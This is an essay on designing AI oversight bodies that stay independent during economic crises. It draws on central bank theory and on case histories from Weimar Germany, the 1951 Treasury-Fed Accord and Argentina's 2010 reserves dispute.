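# Designing AI oversight bodies that keep their independence through economic crises

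## What independence means for a central bank, and which AI bodies are compared with it

An AI oversight body is a public body that regulates or tests artificial intelligence systems. Governments created most of the specialized ones within the last few years, and nobody knows yet how they would fare if a recession or debt crisis made their work a burden on the government. Politicians have pressured central banks for a century, usually when money was short or an election was near, and only some of the banks' protections worked. To learn from that record, a reader needs to know what independence means for a central bank and why economists argue for it.

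A central bank issues a country's money, lends to banks during financial panics and sets the short-term interest rate that most other rates follow. When it raises the rate, loans cost more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effects. Economists generally believe that lower rates reduce unemployment sooner than they raise inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A government that cut rates in the months before an election would therefore see unemployment fall before the vote, while inflation would rise later.

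Central bank independence is the degree to which the bank sets monetary policy without instructions from elected politicians. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) separates goal independence, the freedom to decide what monetary policy is for, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. A bank can have one without the other. New Zealand's central bank at that time had no goal independence, because its governor worked to an inflation path agreed with the government, but it alone decided how to get there. The Bank of England works in a similar way today. An act of 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year (HM Treasury, *Monetary policy remit*, 2025), and the chancellor kept the definition at 2% inflation in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024). When inflation strays too far from that figure,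 the governor and the chancellor have to exchange open letters, as they did on 30 April 2026 after a reading of 3.3% (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026).

The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, has more discretion. Congress gave it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and left it to decide what counts as stable and how to balance the two goals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services*, a committee of twelve sets the interest rate. Its members are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed and four other regional bank presidents who take turns. The committee's decision doesn't need approval from the US president or Congress.

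The president nominates the Federal Reserve's seven governors, and the Senate confirms them. Their 14-year terms are staggered so that one ends every two years. A president who serves four years can therefore expect to fill two seats, or more if governors resign early, as they often do. A president may dismiss a governor only "for cause," which Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, takes to mean serious misconduct in office, not disagreement over policy. The Fed is funded mainly by interest on the government securities it owns, and it gives what is left to the Treasury. Unlike most US agencies, it does not need Congress to appropriate money for it, usually a year at a time, so Congress cannot cut off its funding by leaving it out of a spending bill.

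### Why a government would give the decision away

The economic case for central bank independence rests mostly on incentives rather than expertise, and it would hold even if ministers were better economists than central bankers.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the time-inconsistency problem with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, any sensible government will protect them. So they build there, and army engineers then build the dams. The government made the best available decision at every step and still ended up with the result it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have produced a better result.

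Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed it. In a common textbook form of the model, the policymaker tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = π² + λ[a(π − πᵉ) − k]²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their wage contracts. Inflation above expectations makes labor cheaper for a while, so firms hire more and output rises by *a* percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. The policymaker wants output to be *k* percent above its normal level, perhaps because taxes and benefit rules keep people from working as much as would be good for everyone. The weight λ measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

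The contracts are already in force when the policymaker acts, so πᵉ is fixed. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π to zero gives π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0. But people can do this calculation too. If their expectations are correct, then π = πᵉ, so there is no surprise and the equation reduces to π = λak.

With λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, if everyone expected zero inflation, the policymaker's best choice would be 1.33%, which would raise output somewhat. People who anticipate this expect 1.33%, which raises the best choice to 1.78%. Expecting 1.78% raises it to 1.93%, and so on until it settles at 2%, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. The table gives the loss in each situation, using the public's weight of 0.5 throughout.

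| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker promises zero inflation and keeps the promise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Policymaker promises zero, people believe it, policymaker breaks the promise | 0% | 1.33% | 1.33% | 5.33 |
| Policymaker is free to choose and people know it | 2% | 2% | 0% | 12 |
| An official with λ = 0.1 is free to choose and people know it | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 8.16 |

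The best result comes from breaking a promise that people believe, so nobody should believe the promise. The country therefore ends up in the third row, with inflation and no extra output.

Barro and Gordon modelled whether a government would keep a promise of low inflation to protect its reputation, assuming that the public answers a broken promise with one period of distrust. If the promise is zero inflation, the gain from breaking it equals the loss during the period of distrust. Because the loss comes later, it counts for less, so reputation alone cannot keep inflation at zero, but it can keep it below the level that would otherwise result. On their formulas, a policymaker who values the next period at 90% of the present one can keep inflation to about a twentieth of that level, while one who values it at half can get no lower than a third. A minister who may be out of office by the next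 period is closer to the second case. Barro and Gordon also found that anything that raises the gain from surprise inflation, such as a supply shock or a war, increases money growth and prices. In this model, a crisis therefore increases the temptation to break the promise, and if it also puts the government's survival in doubt, it makes the government value the future less.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The last row of the table shows such an official, with λ = 0.1. The official has little to gain from surprise inflation, and because people know this, inflation is 0.4%. If nothing unexpected happens, no other outcome gets worse.

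An official who puts less weight on output than the public does will offset less of an unexpected shock. Suppose a shock cuts output by 3% after people have signed their contracts. An official with the public's weight of λ = 0.5 would let inflation rise by one point, and output would fall by only 2%. An official with λ = 0.1 would let inflation rise by 0.27 of a point, and output would fall by 2.7%. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and the example supports this. If shocks to output are typically larger than about 1.4%, an official who cares only about inflation does worse for the public than the one with λ = 0.1. The public would be better off with an official who shares its preferences than with the λ = 0.1 official only if shocks are typically larger than about 6.6%.

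Later economists looked for ways to remove the inflation bias without weakening the response to shocks, by changing the official's instructions but not the official's preferences. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proves that a suitably low inflation target can do this, at least where one year's slump does not carry over into the next. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank should have a clear goal set by someone else and be accountable for meeting it. They thought that a bank cut off from politics would probably become too conservative.

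There is also some doubt about whether the model describes what governments and central banks actually do. Robert Hall, a Stanford economist who commented on the paper by Debelle and Fischer, accepted the logic but said he had no satisfying explanation for why central banks were keeping inflation near zero when the theory implied they would inflate. The flood-plain logic is sound, but the size of the bias in a given country is an empirical matter that cannot be determined from the formula λak.

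### The government's budget and fiscal dominance

Ministers have another reason to want low interest rates, and it needs no story about surprises in the labor market. In any year, a government's accounts satisfy an identity:

spending + interest on the debt − taxes = new borrowing + new money

A government can cover a deficit only by selling bonds to the public or by having the central bank create money to buy them. When the central bank is independent, elected politicians choose spending and taxes, the bank chooses how much money to create, and borrowing from the public covers the rest. This works as long as lenders are willing to lend.

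Fiscal dominance is the state in which the government's need for cheap borrowing determines monetary policy. If politicians will not change spending or taxes and lenders want a rate that the government cannot pay, the central bank has to create the money or hold the interest rate down, and it loses control of inflation. Debelle and Fischer modeled a version in which the government can make the central bank finance any deficit the government chooses, in which case they call the bank "a cipher."

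*Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* (Sargent and Wallace, 1981) showed that a central bank that refuses to create money now can be forced to create more later. Suppose the government borrows an extra 1% of GDP to replace the money the bank refused to create. If it pays 5% interest after inflation and the economy grows by 2% a year, that debt grows to about 1.8% of GDP after twenty years, because interest accumulates faster than the economy grows. At some point lenders will take no more debt, and the bank must then create more money than it originally refused to, which leads to higher inflation. The result depends on the government never adjusting its budget and on the interest rate staying above the growth rate.

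How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a model to the US economy and found a small effect. But US federal debt was then about half its current size relative to the economy, so the effect may be larger today.

The budget motive is strong well before things go that far. If a government whose debt equals 100% of GDP can borrow at a rate one percentage point lower, it eventually saves 1% of GDP every year. The saving grows gradually because old bonds keep paying their old rate until they fall due. If a fifth of the debt falls due each year, the government saves 0.2% of GDP in the first year and the full 1% by the fifth. Few tax rises bring in that much, and a rate cut requires no vote in parliament. But a central bank controls short-term rates directly and long-term rates only loosely. If investors conclude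 that the bank is cutting rates to please the treasury, they may demand more interest on long bonds to cover the inflation they now expect.

Surprise inflation helps the treasury too, by reducing the real value of its debt. Barro and Gordon put US public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so one point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. The Fed's revenue from creating money that year was $8 billion. A treasury therefore has a motive to press for low rates whoever is in power, and the motive grows with the debt. Kohn argues that this kind of pressure can threaten a central bank long before outright fiscal dominance, and notes that President Trump has justified his demands for lower rates partly by their effect on the budget.

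### Independence in law and in practice

Legal independence is protection written into statute, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and control of the budget. Actual independence is how far a body decides against the wishes of those in power. A body can have one without the other. Arthur Burns chaired the Fed in the 1970s under a statute that protected its governors, but Richard Nixon still put heavy pressure on him in private. Kohn lists norms that the law leaves out, including appointing qualified people who will use their own judgment and not dismissing them over policy disagreements. The Congressional Research Service adds that such norms can change, particularly when the leadership does.

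Rogoff argues in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that a law can protect a central bank even though the legislature can repeal it, because repeal takes time. He was answering the objection that the central bank is "a mere veil" and that the government will overrule any decision it truly dislikes. Repeal involves committees, hearings and debates, and somebody usually gains from the bank's decision and will use every available procedure to stall. A delay of a year or two may be enough, because surprise inflation only works on people who have already signed their contracts. Kydland and Prescott had proposed a similar delay, with changes to monetary rules taking effect only after two years.

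Rogoff conceded that his answer was incomplete. The difficulty of passing legislation protects a central bank's independence from repeal, but it does much less to stop a president from dismissing a governor and defending the decision in court afterwards, or a governor from giving in to pressure over the phone.

### The AI bodies

AI oversight bodies come in two kinds. An AI regulator has legal power to set requirements, impose penalties or block a model. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, is a regulator. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests models and reports what it finds, usually without power to compel anyone. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are safety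 institutes in this sense, despite their names. A government that wants a regulator to be lenient has to get it to leave its powers unused, which is called forbearance, or change the law. Because an institute has few powers, a government may be able to weaken its oversight just by cutting its budget or withholding its reports.

The inflation model doesn't apply to either kind of body, since AI policy has no measurable counterpart to expected inflation, πᵉ. The flood plain example applies better. A government may announce that it will block unsafe models, and a developer may calculate that no government will block its model in a recession once it has spent tens of billions and thousands of jobs depend on the result. If the developer is right, the announcement will have little effect. That is a reason to want a body that will enforce the rule when ministers would rather not. But regulation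 affects firms and sectors unevenly, and may not deserve the same protection from political pressure as monetary policy.

Four things matter in each of the cases that follow, whether the body sets interest rates or tests AI models. The mandate is what the law tells the body to do and how precisely. Appointments cover who picks its leaders, for how long, and who can remove them. Funding covers who pays and how quickly they can stop. The fourth is emergencies, which are the hardest to write rules for. Rogoff pointed out that nobody drafting a law can foresee every crisis, and that a vague exception for the unforeseen invites abuse.

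## Financing government debt: Germany 1922–1923 and the United States 1942–1951

Germany after the First World War and the United States after the Second both had large war debts, and their central banks kept government borrowing cheap by buying the debt with newly created money. By November 1923 the German mark was worthless. The US Federal Reserve stopped holding up the price of government bonds in March 1951, during the Korean War and against the wishes of President Truman. The German bank was legally at least as independent as the American one, so legal independence alone doesn't explain the different outcomes.

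### Germany: deficits, bills, money, prices

Before 1914 the law limited how much money Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, could issue by requiring it to exchange its notes for gold on demand and hold reserves worth a third of them. War finance needed far more money than these rules allowed, as *Die Politik der Reichsbank u. d. Reichsschatzanweisungen n. d. Kriege* explains, and the government removed the limits when war broke out. Until May 1921 another law restricted the share of government debt in the bank's portfolio, but creative accounting got around it, according to *Fiscal News and Inflationary Expectations in Germany after World War I*.

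Germany's deficits continued in peacetime. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German Hyperinflation* (2024) attributes them to war spending financed by credit, reparations to the Allies, and politicians who would not raise taxes or cut spending for fear of unrest. Econlib's *Hyperinflation in Germany, 1921-1923* recounts that during a railway strike in May 1919, Prussia's finance minister thought "every kind of concession is justified" to keep the trains running. Sargent (1982), in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, puts more weight on reparations. By his figures, the budget would not have been far out of balance without them, except in 1923.

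A Treasury bill is a government's promise to pay a fixed sum within a few months. German savers and private banks bought many of these bills until late 1921, then largely stopped, leaving the Reichsbank to buy them. The bank "discounted" the bills, buying them with new money for slightly less than their face value. The government spent the money and sold the bank new bills when the old ones fell due. According to Econlib, taxes brought in only 21% of the government's income in May 1922, and the rest came from selling bills to the Reichsbank.

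The index to the Reichstag's proceedings dates the law that made the Reichsbank independent to 26 May 1922. The Allies had pressed for it. Until then the government had directed the bank. Afterwards it could only supervise, and the bank's directors made the decisions. Their president, Rudolf Havenstein, held office for life, according to the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank. He could now legally refuse to buy the government's bills, but he kept buying them.

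His reasons seem to have been mostly intellectual. According to Financial History (2022), he thought the falling exchange rate was the root of the trouble and printed notes so that people could afford the higher prices. About 2,000 presses ran around the clock. SAFE's *German hyperinflation 1923 2023*, from a Frankfurt research institute, blames the "real bills" doctrine, which holds that new money is harmless if it finances production, because goods will follow. This explanation fits the bank's lending to firms better than its lending to the state, since borrowing to pay reparations produces no goods.

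The table sets wholesale prices, calculated from Sargent's figures, beside the interest rate at which the Reichsbank lent, from *Fiscal News*.

| Month | Wholesale prices (January 1922 = 1) | Reichsbank's annual rate at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January 1922 | 1 | 5% |
| July 1922 | 2.8 | 6% |
| December 1922 | 40 | 10% |
| April 1923 | 142 | 18% |
| July 1923 | 2,038 | 18% |
| August 1923 | 25,723 | 30% |
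| September 1923 | 653,000 | 90% |

Prices nearly quadrupled between June and July 1923. A firm that borrowed a million marks for that month at 18% a year repaid about 1,015,000 marks, which bought roughly a quarter as much as the original loan had. Sargent considers these loans little different from gifts of public money.

Inflation also widened the deficit that had caused it. The government set taxes in marks and collected them later. If prices double every month, a tax of 100 marks paid two months late is worth only 25 marks at the original prices, so people gained by paying late. In January 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region, and the government paid workers there to strike. It again raised the money by selling Treasury bills to the Reichsbank.

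People got rid of marks as fast as they could, so prices rose faster than the number of notes. Between January 1922 and August 1923 the quantity of Reichsbank notes grew by a factor of 5,748 and prices by a factor of 25,723. All the notes in Germany together could then buy less than a quarter of what they could in January 1922. As each note bought less, the government needed to issue more of them. By the end of October 1923, more than 99% of the notes in circulation were less than thirty days old.

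### How the German inflation ended

On 15 October 1923 the German government decreed a new bank, the Rentenbank, and a new currency, the Rentenmark, each unit of which was worth a trillion old marks. Sargent considers the change of unit cosmetic. In his account, the important change was the limit on the Rentenbank, which could issue at most 3.2 billion Rentenmarks and lend at most 1.2 billion of them to the government. The government was then paying for almost everything with new notes. In mid-November another decree stopped the Reichsbank from discounting Treasury bills. In December the government tested the Rentenbank's managers, who made clear that they would keep to the limit on lending.

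They could do so partly because the government was reducing its need to borrow. A decree of 27 October ordered a 25% cut in the number of government employees, and the railways dismissed 120,000 people in 1923 and 60,000 more in 1924. The Allies suspended reparations payments and then agreed to an easier schedule, the Dawes Plan. In December 1923 the government took in 334 million gold marks and spent 669 million, but in January it took in 521 million and spent 397 million. Prices stopped rising in late November 1923 and stayed roughly level through 1924.

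The ceiling and the budget reform arrived together, so it is hard to say which ended the inflation. Sargent's best evidence that the budget mattered is that money kept growing afterwards. In Poland, which ended its hyperinflation in January 1924, the quantity of notes more than tripled that year while prices barely moved. Gold, foreign currency and private bills backed the new notes instead of government debt. Sargent infers that people value a currency by what they expect the state to do about its budget.

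The economist Marshall Steinbaum called this account "terrible history and questionable economics" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*) and argued that the four inflations in Sargent's title were really one. If he is right, their similar endings are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Scholars also disagree about whether ending the inflation hurt output and employment. Sargent found that both rose once prices were stable. On his index, German production per head went from 54 in 1923 to 77 in 1924. James, in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, finds that stabilization brought substantial recession and unemployment, and notes that it usually meant giving up some sovereignty. Sargent's comparison makes stabilization look better because 1923 was the year of the Ruhr occupation, and the index had stood at 86 in 1922. But on the Mises Institute's figures,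 unemployment had already reached 19% in October 1923 and rose to 28% in December, so the inflation itself must account for some of the damage.

### The American peg, 1942–1950

In April 1942 the Fed agreed to hold the yield on Treasury bills at ⅜% and to keep the yield on long-term government bonds from rising above 2½%, a commitment known as a peg, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*. A bond that pays $2.50 a year yields 2½% if it costs $100, and more if its price falls. To keep the yield down, the Fed had to buy every bond offered at $100. It paid by adding to commercial banks' reserves at the Fed, which allowed the banks to lend more. The Fed could therefore fix the price of government debt only by giving up control over how much money it created.

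The Fed kept pegging Treasury yields for six years after the war ended in 1945 (Hetzel, *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord*). Consumer prices rose 17.6% in the first year after wartime price controls ended and 9.5% in the next. Hetzel, an economist at the Richmond Fed, and Ralph Leach, who joined the Fed's staff in 1950 and took part in the quarrel that followed, later wrote the fullest account of it. *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord* (2001) gives several reasons for the delay in ending the peg.

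The Fed did not believe that it could stop inflation. Most policymakers thought that speculation drove prices up and that a slump would bring them down again. In 1947 the Fed's governors wrote that only "monetary cranks" expected a simple monetary cure. Many people also expected the Depression to return once war spending stopped. The governors also predicted that if they made the debt more expensive, the Treasury would go to the president and the president to Congress, and the Fed's freedom would "in all probability be promptly terminated."

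Truman also had a moral objection. He had bought government bonds during the First World War and watched them lose value, and he did not want that to happen to a new generation of patriotic savers. The Fed eventually answered that small savers now mostly held savings bonds, which they could cash in at a fixed value, and that banks and other financial institutions owned most of the bonds whose price could fall.

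The Treasury accepted somewhat higher short-term rates in 1947 and 1948 because the peg on bills had broken down by itself. The Fed guaranteed the prices of both three-month bills paying ⅜% and one-year securities paying ⅞%, so banks sold it their bills and bought the one-year securities. The 2½% ceiling on long bonds stayed in place.

When Marriner Eccles's term as Fed chairman expired in January 1948, Truman did not reappoint him. A member of Truman's staff said this was to show Eccles "who's boss." But Eccles's separate term as a governor ran until 1958, and he stayed on the Board.

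The Korean War began in June 1950. On 18 August the Fed's rate-setting committee raised the one-year rate from 1¼% to 1⅜%. John Snyder, the Treasury secretary, immediately announced that he would refinance a large block of debt at 1¼%, expecting the Fed to back down. The Fed bought the new issue at the Treasury's price and sold its other short-term securities at lower prices. The refinancing went through, but short-term rates still rose. But in October the Fed's governors assured Snyder that the 2½% ceiling on long bonds was safe.

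China entered the Korean War in late November 1950. Consumers who expected shortages rushed to buy, and from December 1950 to February 1951 prices rose at an annual rate of 21%. Insurance companies had good reason to sell their long bonds to the Fed before the ceiling on yields ended. The Treasury thought a public promise to hold the bonds' price indefinitely would stop the selling. That might have reassured investors who feared a fall in price, but not those who saw inflation eroding their 2½% return, and the Fed's purchases added to inflation. Eccles told his colleagues in February that the Fed had bought $3.5 billion of government securities since May and that the money supply had grown by more than 8% since the war began, while the government ran a budget surplus.

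### January to March 1951

On 17 January Truman and Snyder met Thomas McCabe, the Fed's chairman, and asked for a public commitment to the 2½% rate. The next day Snyder said in a New York speech that McCabe had agreed to that rate for future Treasury issues. McCabe told his colleagues that he had not. Hetzel and Leach find it inconceivable that he would have promised something only the full committee could decide. But their sources come mostly from the Fed's side, and Snyder had the October assurance in writing. Each man may have believed his own version.

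On 25 January Eccles told a congressional committee that the peg had turned the banking system into "an engine of inflation." Four days later the Fed cut the price it would pay for long bonds by about three cents per $100. The bonds had been selling for more than $100, so the ceiling on yields still held, but the White House summoned the whole rate-setting committee, which no president had done before. Hetzel and Leach write that Snyder asked for the meeting, though Snyder told McCabe he had known nothing about it.

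The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, went to the White House on 31 January. Truman called the emergency the greatest the country had ever faced and said that people must not lose confidence in government securities. McCabe described the Fed's duty to keep the economy stable. According to the committee's minutes (Federal Open Market Committee, 1951), nobody discussed particular interest rates or made a promise. Afterwards the members asked Evans, one of the governors, to write a record of the meeting.

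The next morning Truman's press secretary announced that the Fed had pledged to keep government securities stable for as long as the emergency lasted. The Treasury added that this meant keeping them at present prices. That afternoon McCabe received a letter in which Truman thanked the committee for its assurance. McCabe hoped to persuade Truman to withdraw the letter, but the White House released it to the press on 2 February.

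Eccles had already told two reporters, anonymously, that the committee had promised nothing. He now gave newspapers a copy of Evans's record without consulting anyone, and they printed it on Sunday 4 February. The minutes show that the governors had checked the record and agreed that it was accurate, which made it much harder to dismiss than one man's memory, although the St. Louis Fed's timeline describes it as Eccles's personal notes. The political scientist Sarah Binder says in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022) that Eccles exposed a lie by the White House and Truman. Allan Sproul, the committee's vice chairman and president of the New York Fed, was kinder to Truman and thought the Treasury had dictated the letter.

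When the committee met on 6 February, Eccles said he had no apologies to make, and Sproul said he was glad of the release. The committee then voted unanimously that any future leak would be grounds for removal. McCabe asked the committee's lawyer whether the Defense Production Act of 1950, an emergency law, allowed the president to give the committee orders, and the lawyer thought it did not.

The committee, with one dissent, wrote to Truman that he had not asked it to commit to continuing "on this dangerous road." The dissenter, Truman's old friend James Vardaman, had argued on 31 January that in such times the governors stopped being civilian officials and that he would do whatever the commander-in-chief asked.

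Congress helped the Fed less than the outcome might suggest. A joint committee had wanted the Treasury to fit its borrowing to the Fed's policy, an idea Truman's economic advisers opposed in early 1950. But according to the Federal Open Market Committee's minutes of 14 February 1951, Snyder telephoned a senator for help on 10 February, and three Democratic senators then urged McCabe to withdraw the committee's letter to Truman. Representative Wright Patman had already accused the Fed of sabotaging the Treasury. The large banks would not back the Fed either. The Open Market Committee refused to withdraw the letter and told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing situation in the bond market.

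The Treasury had a great deal of debt to refinance and expected to borrow more, and its quarrel with the Fed was unsettling potential bond buyers. With Snyder in the hospital, Assistant Secretary William McChesney Martin negotiated for the Treasury. The Treasury agreed to let holders of 2½% bonds swap them for new bonds that paid 2¾% but could not be sold on the market, only exchanged for five-year notes. The Fed agreed to keep its lending rate at 1¾% until the end of the year and to spend up to $200 million supporting the price of the five-year notes during the swap. Martin asked that nobody write down Snyder's acceptance of the limit.

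On 4 March 1951, the Treasury and the Fed announced a "full accord" in one sentence that did not mention interest rates. When the swap began, the Fed spent the $200 million on bonds in three days. The Treasury asked it to keep buying, but it refused. By the second half of the year, long-term bonds had fallen from about $100.75 to about $97.

Right after the announcement, Truman asked McCabe to resign. McCabe agreed on the condition that his successor be acceptable to the Fed, and Truman chose Martin. Many people at the Fed and on Wall Street concluded that the Treasury had recaptured the Fed by installing its own man. But Martin kept the peg from returning, and in 1953 his committee declared that it did not support any pattern of bond prices and yields. When Martin met Truman on a New York street years later, Truman called him a traitor.

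### Law, budgets, opinion and people

Changes in the law don't match what happened in either country. The Reichsbank became legally independent in May 1922, and by July prices were rising 50% a month. The new law stopped the German government from giving the bank orders but didn't limit how much the bank could lend to the state. In the United States, Congress had not changed the Fed's legal position between its obedience in 1950 and its refusal in 1951. An AI regulator would be in a position similar to the Reichsbank's if ministers couldn't instruct it but it could exempt any company it liked.

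Limits on central bank lending to the government worked better, as long as the government could fund itself without exceeding them. Germany removed one limit in 1914 and evaded another until 1921, but its 1923 ceiling held alongside a reformed budget. Czechoslovakia capped its unbacked notes in April 1919, kept to the cap by raising taxes, including a levy on property, and avoided the hyperinflation that its neighbors suffered.

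Hjalmar Schacht became president of the Reichsbank, over its directors' objections, after Havenstein died on 20 November 1923. He later blamed the hyperinflation on the bank's independence. Manifold Finance's *German Hyperinflation* repeats his claim that the Allies imposed private control of the bank in 1922 and that private banks and speculators then wrecked the mark with the bank's help. The Reichsbank's cheap loans to firms did make the inflation worse, but by May 1922 wholesale prices were already about 25 times their January 1919 level.

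The state of the budget explains more of the difference between the two central banks. In the spring of 1922 the Reichsbank was supplying about four-fifths of the German government's income, so a refusal would have left the state unable to pay its bills. The US government had run a combined surplus of nearly $13 billion in the four or five years before the Fed refused, so the refusal made its borrowing more expensive but did not threaten its ability to pay. Even the Fed officials who rebelled would have given way if the budget had been worse. Sproul accepted in January 1951 that large deficits might require pegging interest rates, though at a higher level, and Eccles thought the Fed could not have fought inflation during the Second World War. The surpluses began years before the Fed rebelled, so they explain why it could win in 1951 but not why it waited until then.

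Inflation and a change of mind better explain the timing. In 1947 Eccles blamed inflation on wartime deficits, but in February 1951 he told the committee, "We are almost solely responsible for this inflation." Havenstein never reached that conclusion, and because he had a life term, nobody could replace him with someone who had. Still, his death cannot have ended the inflation, because the new ceiling and the ban on discounting Treasury bills were already in place.

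Security of tenure had the opposite effect in Washington. Truman could take the chairmanship from Eccles but not his seat on the Federal Reserve Board, and Eccles was at the White House meeting only because he still had that seat.

Public opinion is harder to judge. McCabe thought that the financial press, a business group and the main farmers' organization leaned toward the Fed. Hetzel and Leach attribute Truman's final retreat to his collapsing popularity, above all after he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea. But he dismissed MacArthur on 10 April, five weeks after the Accord, so the resulting loss of popularity may explain why he did not retaliate but cannot explain why the Treasury settled.

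Historians also disagree about what the Accord achieved. Federal Reserve History's *The Treasury-Fed Accord* treats it as the beginning of the Fed's independence from the government's finances. Moe (2022), in *Marriner Eccles e o Tesouro em 1951*, thinks Eccles wanted a central bank that gave equal weight to fighting inflation and preventing depressions, and warns against reading the Accord as the final triumph of independence. Mitchell, in *When intra-governmental relations turned sour*, prefers the earlier arrangement, under which the Fed could set the yield on government debt of any maturity. His view has some support from 1949, when prices fell with the peg still in place. After the Accord, inflation fell to about 3% in late 1951 and below 1.5% in 1952, but Truman had also frozen wages and prices and Congress had raised taxes, so the Accord can't explain the whole drop.

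The Accord had no legal force, and a later president could have ignored it. It had time to become established because Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, also wanted stable prices. According to Kohn, Lyndon Johnson later privately put substantial pressure on Martin.

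## Governors dismissed: Argentina 2010 and Turkey 2018–2023

Truman replaced two chairmen but never tried to remove anyone from the Fed's board. Presidents in Argentina and Turkey went further, dismissing central bank governors whose terms were fixed by law. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner removed one in 2010 because she wanted the bank's dollars. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed three between 2019 and 2021, mainly because he wanted lower interest rates.

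### The Argentine reserves

A central bank's reserves are the gold and foreign currency it keeps to pay for imports and support its currency in a crisis. At the end of 2009 Argentina's central bank held $47.5 billion in reserves. The government had about $13 billion of international debt falling due in 2010 and a budget gap of between $2 billion and $7 billion, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. Borrowing abroad had been difficult since the country's default in 2001.

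On 14 December 2009 Fernández created a "Bicentennial Fund" by decree, which the official gazette published the next day (Boletín Oficial's *Decreto Nº 2010/2009* (2009)). She ordered the central bank to transfer $6,569 million, about 14% of its reserves, to repay international lenders ($2,187 million) and private bondholders ($4,382 million). In return the bank would get a ten-year Treasury bill that it could not sell. The bill would pay at most one percentage point below LIBOR, a benchmark rate for loans between banks. One-year LIBOR was then about 1%, so the government would be borrowing at almost no interest.

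The president also had to get around two laws. One let the government use reserves only to repay international lenders, and only reserves left over after the bank had backed every peso it had issued. The other, the bank's charter, restricted its lending to the government. Fernández's decree amended the first law to cover private creditors and declared that the new Treasury bill did not count as lending under the second. She could do this because an Argentine "decree of necessity and urgency" has the force of law, though the constitution allows one only when exceptional circumstances make it impossible to pass a law in the ordinary way.

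Martín Redrado, who had run the bank since 2004, stalled for three weeks. He worried about the "holdouts," bondholders who had refused the government's 2005 offer to settle its defaulted debt. Euromoney's *Argentina* explains that if the government could spend the bank's dollars as its own, these creditors might persuade a foreign court to let them seize the dollars. In April 2010 a New York judge ruled that holdouts could take about $105 million that the bank kept at the New York Fed. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2011.

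On 6 January 2010 Fernández asked Redrado to resign, and he answered that only Congress could remove him. The central bank's charter let the president dismiss a board member, but only after a recommendation from a special congressional committee (Stabroek News' *Argentine president fires central bank chief* (2010)). The next day she dismissed him by decree for misconduct, arguing that Congress was in recess and that its advice would not have bound her anyway. On 8 January a judge suspended both decrees and reinstated Redrado.

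Miguel Pesce, the bank's vice president, gave the government's legal argument. He said that the bank was independent but not exempt from the constitution, and that a decree with the force of law binds a central bank like anybody else (MercoPress' *Mrs. Kirchner gets her way and will pay debts with central bank* (2010)). He was right if the decree was valid, but the president had written it herself and Congress had not yet reviewed it. On 13 January, eight of the sixteen members of the congressional committee that reviews such decrees declared the dismissal valid (Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día Nº 117* (2010)).

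Redrado resigned at the end of January, accusing the president of "permanently trampling institutions," as MercoPress (2010) reported. Fernández replaced him with Mercedes Marcó del Pont, an economist who had proposed a broader mandate for the bank while in Congress.

On 1 March Fernández repealed the original decree and issued two new ones for the same two sums (Boletín Oficial (2010)). The law already allowed the $2,187 million for international lenders, so only the payment to bondholders was still open to challenge. The bank transferred the $4,382 million straight away. Another judge froze the money, but on 30 March an appeals court released it, reasoning that the repeal of the first decree had ended the original lawsuit (Marval's *Use of the Central Bank reserves in Argentina* (2010)). The government got all its money fifteen weeks after it first asked. Rogoff argued that delay can protect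 a central bank, but it did not help here, because most of a year's debt payments can wait until April.

### The 2012 charter

Until 2012 the bank's purpose was to preserve the value of the peso (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). In March 2012 Congress passed Law 26,739, which required the bank to promote monetary stability, financial stability, employment and "economic development with social equity" within the framework of the national government's policies.

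The law also removed the rule that reserves must back the money in circulation (Consejo Salta's *Ley 26739 y Decreto 462/2012* (2012)). That rule had determined which reserves the government could use in 2009. The old charter had let the bank advance the Treasury up to 12% of the money it had issued, plus up to 10% of the past year's government revenue to pay foreign debts. The new charter let the Treasury spend the revenue-based advances on anything and allowed advances of another 10% of revenue in exceptional circumstances.

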